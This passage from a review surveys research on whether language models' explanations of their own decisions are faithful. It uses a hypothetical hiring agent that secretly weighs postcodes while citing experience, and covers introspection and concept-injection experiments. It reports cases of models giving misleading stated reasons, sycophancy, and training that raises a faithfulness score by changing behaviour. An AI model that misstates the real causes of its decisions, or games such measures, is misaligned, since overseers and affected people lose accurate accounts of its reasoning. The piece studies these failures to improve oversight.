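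The scores may also overstate how much the explanations help. Without an explanation, the predictors too often predicted that changing a case would change the decision. The three weaker predictors made this mistake in 30 to 39 per cent of the cases where the decision had stayed the same, and explanations cut the rate to between 15 and 20 per cent. An explanation might reduce this error merely by making the original decision sound settled. The two stronger predictors made the mistake less often, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Their gain was also smaller as a share of the possible improvement, at about 24 per cent against roughly 34. A careful employer should expect a benefit closer to that of the stronger predictors.

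To check whether any sensible explanation would score as well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, even when the outside model was stronger. The substitutes still did well, scoring 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models, where the difference was largest, compared with 35.9 per cent for the models' own explanations.

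### When a stated principle fails

Some explanations can make predictions worse even when explanations improve them on average. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6 to 9 per cent for the larger commercial models.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill the women, and GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. A reader who believed its explanation would have expected it to go straight on again. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices,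 but the model never mentioned sex in its explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on the same question. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could explain one such reversal, though it is a less likely explanation for two.

Of the seven datasets, the moral dilemmas had the lowest average score, at 6 per cent, and the diabetes dataset had the highest, at 43 per cent. All four Gemma models had negative scores on the dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30 per cent, so a predictor would have done better to ignore its explanations.

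Hidden prejudice doesn't seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations, however. When models predicted a person's income, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the changed case had a different education level or occupation. Changing sex, race or age did not affect how likely they were to mislead. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task. A hiring agent might therefore describe its treatment of experience badly without concealing a prejudice.

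### Which changed cases to use

An explanation's score depends heavily on which counterfactuals are used to test it. For the agent that requires five years' experience on one side of the river and two on the other, "too little experience" scored 0 when half of the 100 changed applications had a new postcode. If only 10 had a new postcode, the predictions would be right in 90 cases, and the same incomplete explanation would score 0.8.

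Mayne and colleagues tried to avoid arbitrary choices by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. Random edits can produce nonsense, such as a patient whose details contradict each other, and changing one feature at a time misses features that matter only in combination. If a case differs too much from the original, the explanation may not help anyone predict the model's answer. In an example they take from earlier research, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. This doesn't help someone predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill unless they know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

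Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven ways of making counterfactuals from yes-or-no questions. Some had a language model write new questions freely. Others made a controlled change, such as replacing "all" with "some", swapping a key term for a near-synonym or adding a relevant fact. Explanations helped both the human participants and the two language models that served as judges predict answers, but no method consistently showed the largest gain. Swapping a key term most often showed the largest gain with the weaker judge, while changing words like "all" was among the best and most stable methods with the stronger one. Explanations helped the stronger judge little on questions with added facts, because it already found the answers to those easiest to predict without an explanation.

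The judge's ability mattered even more than the method. Explanations given after the answer raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 31.5 points on average and the stronger one's by 15.6. Hong and Roth treat the counterfactuals that produce larger gains as the more informative test, but choosing counterfactuals this way will also make the explanations look better than they are.

In a related test, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, have a model write other inputs that could have the same explanation, then check whether the model gives those inputs the same output. They found that the explanations were insufficient to determine the output, and that larger or more accurate models did no better. They also prove that if a model's output can vary under the same explanation, the explanation may be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient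 for another. For example, "too little experience" could be all an employer needs to know about applications from one side of the river, but misleading about applications from the whole city.

The type of case matters too. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to ordinary user requests, then edited each request 5 to 15 times to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b". Two Qwen models' explanations of their own odd behaviour didn't help any of five predictors forecast the effects of such edits.

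Reasoning traces could mislead in the same way. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its trace gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Classifying a patient from a short list of features leaves few possible reasons, most of them sensible, whereas the investigator sought out behaviour that nobody would expect. Screening applicants resembles the medical task, so the agent's explanations may well help with ordinary decisions. But the employer is most likely to ask for an explanation when a decision looks strange, and the evidence for those cases is much less encouraging.

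### Traces, explanations and outside measurements

A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared several sources of explanation on the same task. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning traces raised the judge's exact-match accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations the models wrote after answering raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points.

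An explanation from outside the model did better than the second kind of self-report. The researchers altered parts of the passage, found which sentence most affected the answer, and put that sentence into a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on..."). This raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when a language model rewrote the same evidence in more fluent prose.

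Hong and Roth's earlier study found no advantage for traces over explanations written afterwards, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks. But the employer usually gets only the explanation written afterwards. If she can run the agent many times, she may learn more by measuring what affects its decisions than by asking it.

### Asking the model what would change its decision

The employer can ask the agent to make a prediction itself, rather than leaving an observer to infer one from its explanation. Madsen and colleagues describe this test with a résumé. The model makes a recommendation, then edits the résumé in a way it predicts would reverse the recommendation. In a separate session, without access to its earlier answers, it judges the edited version. If the recommendation reverses, the edit was a faithful explanation of what would change it.

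An agent could pass by rewriting the whole résumé, which would reveal almost nothing about its reasons. The edit should therefore be as small as possible. If $f(x)$ is the model's decision on input $x$ and $d$ measures the distance between two texts, the ideal counterfactual is

$$x'=\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

Mayne and colleagues had already called such edits unreliable in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues found that the edits' success depends strongly on model size. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model had to edit a text to reverse its own verdict on whether a film review was positive, or on whether one sentence followed from another. The share of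 edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

This may reflect the models' grasp of the task more than their knowledge of themselves. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would reverse almost any competent reader's verdict on a review, so a large model can succeed without knowing anything particular about how it decides. A hiring agent that secretly relied on postcodes would be a harder test, because general knowledge about hiring would not lead it to edit the address.

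The prompt also affected the results. When the model was asked to name the main reasons for its verdict before editing those parts of the text, its edits were smaller and agreed better with the passages that people had marked as relevant, but they reversed its verdict less often. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt made the explanations look better without making them more faithful. An employer who asks a model for its reasons and then for a counterfactual could likewise get an explanation that looks better but is less accurate.

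### Training models to pass

Because the test produces a score, developers can train models to raise it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models questions with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. Another model read the reasoning trace and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the tested model rewrote its trace to state the cue's influence correctly. The researchers then trained the tested model towards traces that led to correct predictions and away from those that led to wrong ones.

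They measured how well the reader detected the cue's influence with

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of real influences it detected and FPR the share of false alarms. A model that blamed the cue every time would score zero, as would one that never did. Training improved the score by about 35 points. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the reader's detection rate rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. By the reasoning about likelihood ratios in the previous section, a finding of influence would then multiply the odds by at least 29.

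The cues still influenced the models after training. In one example, a woman asked whether she was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought she was not. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called the matter minor. After training, it was just as sycophantic, but a reader could now tell from its trace. It wrote there that people would typically consider the act unacceptable, and that it would adjust its answer to match her view.

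These gains carried over to new cues and new sets of questions. However, scores rose only from 53 to 57 points for cues that argued against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, compared with 34 to 72 for cues in favour of one. A postcode that counts against an applicant may be closer to a cue against an option. With varied counterfactual questions instead of cues, training raised the reader's accuracy by only about 2 points, and Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings.

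*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* used reinforcement learning. Models tried many responses and were rewarded for mentioning an inserted factor exactly when that factor had changed their decision. When the factor was a random word, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The training transferred slightly to a different kind of factor, a user's stated opinion, for Llama (0.18) but not for Qwen.

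The paper reports higher correlations, of 0.66 and 0.61, after training on users' opinions, but it gives the same two figures for a separate experiment in which models only had to detect an influence, so one pair may be a mistake. The models in that experiment learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their decision, but they still left the factor out when asked to explain themselves freely.

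Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap between answering a direct question and giving an open explanation. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and another to write full explanations. They tested both on moral disputes in which the user had stated an opinion. The first copy cited the opinion as an influence in 82 per cent of the cases where it had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. For the second, the figures were 84 and 82 per cent. Training had taken the second copy from almost never mentioning the user's opinion in its explanations to nearly always mentioning it, so its explanations were still no help in telling when the opinion had mattered.

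The much larger Qwen3.5-397B did better, with 61 and 31 per cent. But on the odd behaviours from ordinary requests, both models' trained explanations helped only weak predictors and misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### When behaviour changes to fit the explanation

A model can also improve its score by changing its decisions rather than its explanations. Suppose training rewards the screening agent when an explanation such as "too little experience" leads to correct predictions. The agent could learn to mention the postcode, or it could stop using it. Either change would raise the score, but only the first would make the agent better at explaining the decisions it used to make.

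This happened on two of Hase and Potts's datasets, one on everyday ethics and one on law, where the reader became more accurate because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even without the trace. The reinforcement-learning study has a related weakness. Its researchers identified the influential factors from the original model and never updated those labels, so they warn that some of the gain may come from the model's decisions shifting towards the labels.

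This is a defect in the measurement for a researcher who wants to know whether explanations have improved. NSG subtracts the accuracy without explanations, which removes the part of the gain that comes from more predictable answers. But a model could still raise its score by adopting an unusual rule, stating it and then following it, because its answers would be hard to predict without the explanation and easy to predict with it.

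The employer might welcome the same change. If the agent says that it requires five years' experience regardless of address, and from then on does so, the employer can rely on its explanation as a policy. People also treat a stated reason partly as a commitment, and expect a manager who gives one to apply it to the next case. But the change doesn't make the explanation of an earlier decision true. The applicant the agent rejected for her postcode still got a false reason, and the employer would need to look at her case again.

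A predictable policy can also be a bad one, such as rejecting every applicant. If the agent sees its earlier explanation when it decides the changed case, it may match that explanation only to be consistent. Madsen and colleagues prevented this by using separate sessions, and the employer should likewise run each changed application in a new conversation.

Developers can limit how much a model's behaviour changes as it learns to explain itself by penalising departures from its original behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Introspective Coupling*, where they trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a certain cue. The training labels all described the original model, but the model's behaviour still shifted slightly, so some labels no longer fitted. In those cases, its explanations matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time on hinted questions,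 82 per cent on moral judgements and 63 per cent on whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than the trained model's.

The explanations followed the behaviour, which is a better result than imitating the labels alone would produce. Guo and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside the model by transplanting internal states from one prompt into another and measuring the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. Some correlation is unsurprising, since the transplanted states also carry information about the question, which a model could use to work out both replies separately. The difference between the two models is more interesting evidence than the correlation alone that training had linked explanation to decision.

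### Good predictions without grounding

A high score doesn't establish that an explanation is grounded. A recruiter who had never used the agent could read the job advertisement, write "the agent selects applicants with five years' experience" and help a colleague predict its decisions. This explanation would be useful because it describes how almost any sensible reader would treat the case, and many self-explanations are useful for the same reason.

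Much of the measured gain seems to be of this kind. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations by outside models scored about nine tenths as high as the models' own explanations. In Hong and Roth's study of Wikipedia passages, Llama 3's reasoning traces raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted other models' answers. The traces evidently contained mostly information about the passage and the question.

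Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage of self-explanations to privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an observer of its behaviour lacks. Even if they are right, a model's explanation of a particular decision need not draw on the process that produced that decision. In a summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned facts about its own habits during training. An agent that had learned that it usually judges applicants on experience could explain most of its rejections correctly, but it would give the same explanation even when it had rejected someone because of her postcode.

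A grounded explanation can also fail the test. The stricter agent described earlier, which also requires an address across the river, could truthfully cite the applicant's experience and still reject her once she had five years. The score alone doesn't show whether an explanation was incomplete or made up.

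## Whether a model knows its own decision better than an observer does

An employer who wants to know why the agent rejected an applicant could give the advertisement, the résumé and the verdict to any capable model and ask it for the likely reason, instead of asking the agent. The agent's own answer is more useful only if the agent has privileged access, meaning information about itself that the other model lacks. Without privileged access, even a correct self-explanation is only a good guess that an outsider could have made.

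Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain privileged access with the example of hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a medical measurement. By their definition, a language model has privileged access to a fact if it can reliably work out the fact because its internal states encode it, and an observer who has only the model's input and output texts can't. An agent would meet both conditions if it could report how a postcode affected its decision when nobody could infer this from the transcript. The employer could still discover the effect by running the agent many times with different postcodes, so the agent's privileged access would mainly save her those runs.

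### Predicting oneself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model has privileged access to information about itself. If it does, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same examples of that behaviour.

Researchers asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. Suppose a model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate session, the researchers quoted the same prompt and asked for the second character of the model's response, which would be "u". They asked about a property of the response so that the model couldn't answer by simply continuing the quoted prompt. Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the option that brought more wealth. The models had to answer without a reasoning trace.

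Before any training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on datasets not used in training. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment on whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer.

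| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Behaviour | Accuracy of its own predictions (%) | Accuracy of the other model's predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Properties of short responses | 48.5 | 31.8 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | Properties of short responses | 49.4 | 36.6 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Giving way to a hint or challenge | 74.5 | 76.5 (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own short responses better than the other model did. GPT-4o has greater general ability, but its accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent even with more data. Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, using no questions about itself in that training. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4 per cent of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7 per cent.

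They suggest that a model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write and then computing the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on questions about long responses, such as what they would name the main character of a story, because a model can't work out a whole story before producing its first word.

Self-simulation could help the employer, because an agent that could simulate its verdict on the same résumé with a different postcode would know whether the postcode mattered. But an agent usually reasons at length before it decides, so its verdict is more like the story than like "Fuji". The experiment on hints and challenges comes closest to the employer's question because it tested predictions of what would sway the model, and the outsider did slightly better at it.

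### Advantages that an outsider shares

A model may also predict its own answers better than another model does merely because models trained on different data tend to give different answers, and each tends to predict the answer it would give itself. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore included comparisons between very similar models. They asked 21 open models whether sentences were grammatical, and checked the answers against the probabilities that the models gave to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. The models that Binder and colleagues compared were much less alike, so differences between the models may account for part of the advantage they found.

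A model's correct report of its temperature, or randomness setting, can look like self-knowledge even when it is a guess that an outsider could make from the same text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a short sentence about elephants and then estimate its temperature. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* reports a follow-up in which the researchers also told models what kind of sentence to write. The models generally reported a high temperature after a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Overall, they did no better than chance, and no better than a different model that read the same text.

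Several studies from 2026 compared insiders with outsiders on questions closer to the employer's, and most found little or no difference:

- Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each did as well when it had learned about the other model as the other model did when it had learned about itself.
- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that a Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. An advantage for self-explanation appeared between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on a single task.
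- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models estimated how often they would behave in certain ways. After reading records of their own past behaviour, their estimates had a correlation of 0.19 with the truth. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records about them, reached 0.28.
- *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the considerations on which a forecast would turn. They were about one percentage point better with their own forecasts than with another model's.

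These results seem to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations help observers slightly more than outside explanations do. They could both be right if models have some privileged access to their own decisions but explain them mostly from general knowledge. Two of the four studies used fairly small models, which may have less access than larger ones. Still, these comparisons alone give an employer little reason to prefer the agent's account to a well-informed outsider's.

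### Adding a known thought

Comparisons of this kind can't tell researchers what a model had access to, because they observe only behaviour. Lindsey used a more direct method, concept injection, in which he changed a Claude model's internal states himself and asked the model whether it noticed. The procedure for a concept such as bread is as follows:

1. Record the internal states when the model is about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The difference, $v$, represents the concept.
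2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind, and that only some trials will contain one.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On the injection trials, add a multiple of $v$ to the internal states $h$ at one layer while the model reads the question and replies:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The text is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't detect the injection by reading it. It could still infer the injection from its own reply, because a large enough $\alpha$ makes a model talk about bread. In one trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" while describing its normal state, and then reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

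Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best injection strength and at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. One denial of an injected thought, "ocean", was followed by the sentence "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect a thought. A report of an injected thought was therefore strong evidence of one, but a denial was only weak evidence against it.

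An injection might simply have made the model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found that it did not say yes more often. He also wanted evidence that the model represents having a thought, in addition to having it. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the stimulation. A model is less likely to answer a question about whether it notices a thought in this way, but Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence.

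### Detecting a change without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Again there were no false alarms, in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. Among coherent replies, Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 31.7 per cent. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 per cent of the time, and Llama at most 12.9 per cent.

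"Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common mistake. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, with no apparent connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection also pushes it to talk about that concept. In support, they found that the models named the right concept much less often when the injection stopped before the reply began.

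In another experiment, the injected word also appeared in the conversation before the question. At one layer, this raised the rate at which Qwen correctly named the word from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent. Its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. The model apparently used the word in the conversation to infer what had been injected, much as an agent might use an applicant's résumé to infer why it had rejected them.

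Their checks for a tendency to say yes were less reassuring than Lindsey's. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say so of itself. At one of the better settings, where it did distinguish the two, it still said it felt as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3 per cent. It reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of these, so it does detect some injections, but its yes answers are less trustworthy than the absence of false alarms suggests.

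### An odd prompt or an altered state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even detection may not be specific to the model's internal states. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my states" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by telling the model in a prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept, without injecting anything.

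Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often classified this prompt as an injection. The researchers then let the models choose between an altered prompt, an altered state and no change. Llama performed near chance and favoured the altered state, while Qwen mostly chose no change. Singh and colleagues infer that the models could have passed the original test by detecting that something was odd, though they don't claim that the models lack introspection.

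They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own internal states. One set of labels described how strongly a model's knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, competed with a false statement in the prompt that the capital was Rome. Llama 3 70B predicted one kind of label correctly 46 per cent of the time, while a simple classifier given only an initial encoding of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50 per cent of the time. So a reader may be able to guess a label from the text even when researchers calculated it from internal states.

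Singh and colleagues hold that introspection requires a model to form a representation *about* its own states, in addition to having privileged access to them. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity grew too large, and that this would be accurate without monitoring anything in their sense. The employer doesn't need the model to meet this further requirement, because a rule that reliably printed "the postcode changed this decision" would give her the information she needs. Lederman and Mahowald's result is the greater problem for her, because an agent that could report only that something unusual had happened would have to guess at the reason.

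### How models detect an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept and found two stages. Some components, mostly in the layers soon after the injection, respond to disturbances in many directions. These suppress later components that otherwise make the model say no. Researchers would not expect to find this much machinery if detection were only a bias towards "yes". Naming the concept depends largely on other machinery in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between detecting and naming.

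Training after the initial next-token stage creates the ability. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. In successive versions of another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Some later training also seems to hide the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's denial that it notices anything may therefore be partly a habit acquired in training.

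In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models to say where in a prompt a concept had been injected. They injected the concept at one of ten marked positions, or at none, and took the first token of the model's response as its answer. Three open models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of injection trials on average, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing among the positions. The models also wrongly named a position in 11 to 37 per cent of trials without an injection. These figures somewhat overstate the models' ability, since the researchers had selected the concepts that each model located best.

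Zou and colleagues then identified the attention heads involved, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. One group of heads controlled whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When they combined the first group's outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the position supplied by the later heads.

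Other studies found almost no ability to report internal changes. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could report alterations to their internal states. Their reports ranked an altered run above an unaltered one with probability 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet probes of the internal states detected the alteration with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy in the two models where he used them. After training, one model reported alterations almost perfectly. Another always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was noticeably lower when Ferrara had altered its states.

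*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports the same pattern for an internal state associated with pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could read it from the network at the point where the answer formed. The model didn't report the state more often than in matched controls, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement comes from where and how strongly researchers intervene. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The fully pretrained base model, before any later training, was right in 89.6 per cent of trials when they made the change at the very start of the network, but in 37.7 per cent when they made it a few layers later. Ferrara's low scores and Zou and colleagues' high ones are therefore compatible.

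Rubin and colleagues also found that the location is very easy to read from the network. Early in training, a probe found the altered sentence in 98.3 per cent of trials, while the model answered at chance. A probe did far better than chance even in a network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a clear trace that later layers carry, so a model that learns to report it hasn't necessarily gained access to anything else about its computation.

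Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could use information about their own internal states to control those states. Four models repeated one fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition they received a score calculated from their internal states, for example from how positive the sentence appeared there. Nothing in the conversation indicated what the score measured, so a model could raise it deliberately only by using information about its own states. In the main sentiment results, the measure rose whether the researchers rewarded positive states, negative states or nothing in particular. Some differences between these conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

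All the injection studies test whether a model detects an artificial disturbance, which in Rubin and colleagues' main test was four times the typical size of an internal state. This limits what they show about hiring, where a postcode that lowers an applicant's chances does so through the model's ordinary processing. If models detect injections because they are unusual, they may have no comparable way to detect a bias that is normal for them.

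### Preferences taught only through choices

Atkinson and colleagues studied an influence that belongs to the model's normal way of deciding. They took 100 pairings of a character with a kind of product, such as Gregor Samsa buying washing machines, and drew five random weights for each. The weights, $p_1$ to $p_5$, say how much the character likes or dislikes attributes such as noise and price. An option with attribute values $x_i$, which range from $a_i^{\min}$ to $a_i^{\max}$, is worth

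$$U(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_i\,\frac{x_i-a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max}-a_i^{\min}}$$

The researchers trained models to choose the option with the higher value. The training examples contained only pairs of options and the right choice, not the attribute weights or a description of them. In separate sessions, where each model couldn't see its earlier choices, they asked it to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100.

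They could then compare three sets of weights: the ones they had intended, the ones implied by the model's choices, and the ones the model reported. Decision performance is the correlation between the first two, and faithfulness is the correlation between the last two. Even before the training, every model except the smallest gave reports that matched its choices better than chance, presumably because the same general ideas about products shaped both.

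Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before its reports of how it chose became faithful. After 1,000 training steps, its decision performance was 0.82 and its faithfulness 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller Qwen models also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't become faithful. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of their real preferences, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

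The improvement seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. The researchers had trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the unchanged original model. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the later version of the model lost its preferences five to six layers earlier in the network than the less faithful one. They then trained Qwen3-14B, which had not reported faithfully before, with adapters in only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and its reports became much more faithful. One explanation is that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is available before the layers that produce the description.

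Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models to look for a cause shared by the decision and the report. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early, unfaithful version of Qwen3-32B and the other from the late, faithful one. In every pair, both models chose well, but only the one that started from the late version reported faithfully.

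They compared the models with a technique called attribution patching. For each model, they turned up the new adapter's contribution in steps from nothing to full strength, and estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the resulting change in the model's output. They did this once while the model was deciding and once while it was reporting. The results are two long lists of scores, $a_D$ and $a_R$, whose similarity is

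$$\frac{a_D\cdot a_R}{\lVert a_D\rVert\,\lVert a_R\rVert}$$

The similarity score equals 1 if deciding and reporting rely on the same parts of the model in the same proportions, and about 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the most important layer was the 38th for both tasks. In the unfaithful models, it was the 38th for reporting but the 49th for deciding.

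Because these scores are estimates, the researchers also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that the faithful reports were grounded, since changing what drives the choices also changes the reports.

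The method can't yet certify an individual model as faithful. Similarity varied widely among the faithful models, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so their scores overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. The faithful models also all shared one starting point and the unfaithful models another, so some other difference between the two starting points may have contributed to the gap. Across 100 characters within one model, similarity and faithfulness had a correlation of only 0.197. The adapters and simple five-part preferences are also very different from a hiring agent's normal operation. A partial replication with Google's Gemma 4 again linked faithful reports to earlier layers, but not to the sudden improvement late in training.

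The experiment also doesn't establish privileged access in the strict sense. An observer who saw enough of the model's choices could calculate the weights, as the researchers did. And the model reported a standing preference, which it may have stored during training, instead of observing one decision as it happened. Such reports would still be very useful to the employer. If the agent told her that it gave postcodes a weight of −60, she would know its policy without running hundreds of trials, though she would need to check each case to see whether the applicant's postcode had decided it.

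### How a model says it adds

Models can also do a task well but wrongly describe how they did it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

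The question about addition was harder than the one about washing machines because it required an explanation of the computation, which an employer doesn't need. Atkinson and colleagues asked only which features mattered and by how much.

The two cases also differ in how much general knowledge could help the model explain itself. Human writing is full of explanations of how to add, and the model gave the standard one. Human writing contains nothing about the random preferences of Gregor Samsa, so a model could report them correctly only by drawing on what it had learned from the choices. Hiring is more like addition, because there are standard explanations for rejecting someone, such as "too little experience". To find out whether a hiring agent can do better than give a standard explanation, researchers would have to train it to follow a rule that no hiring guide would suggest, and then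 ask it why it rejected someone.

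## Agents questioned about long tasks

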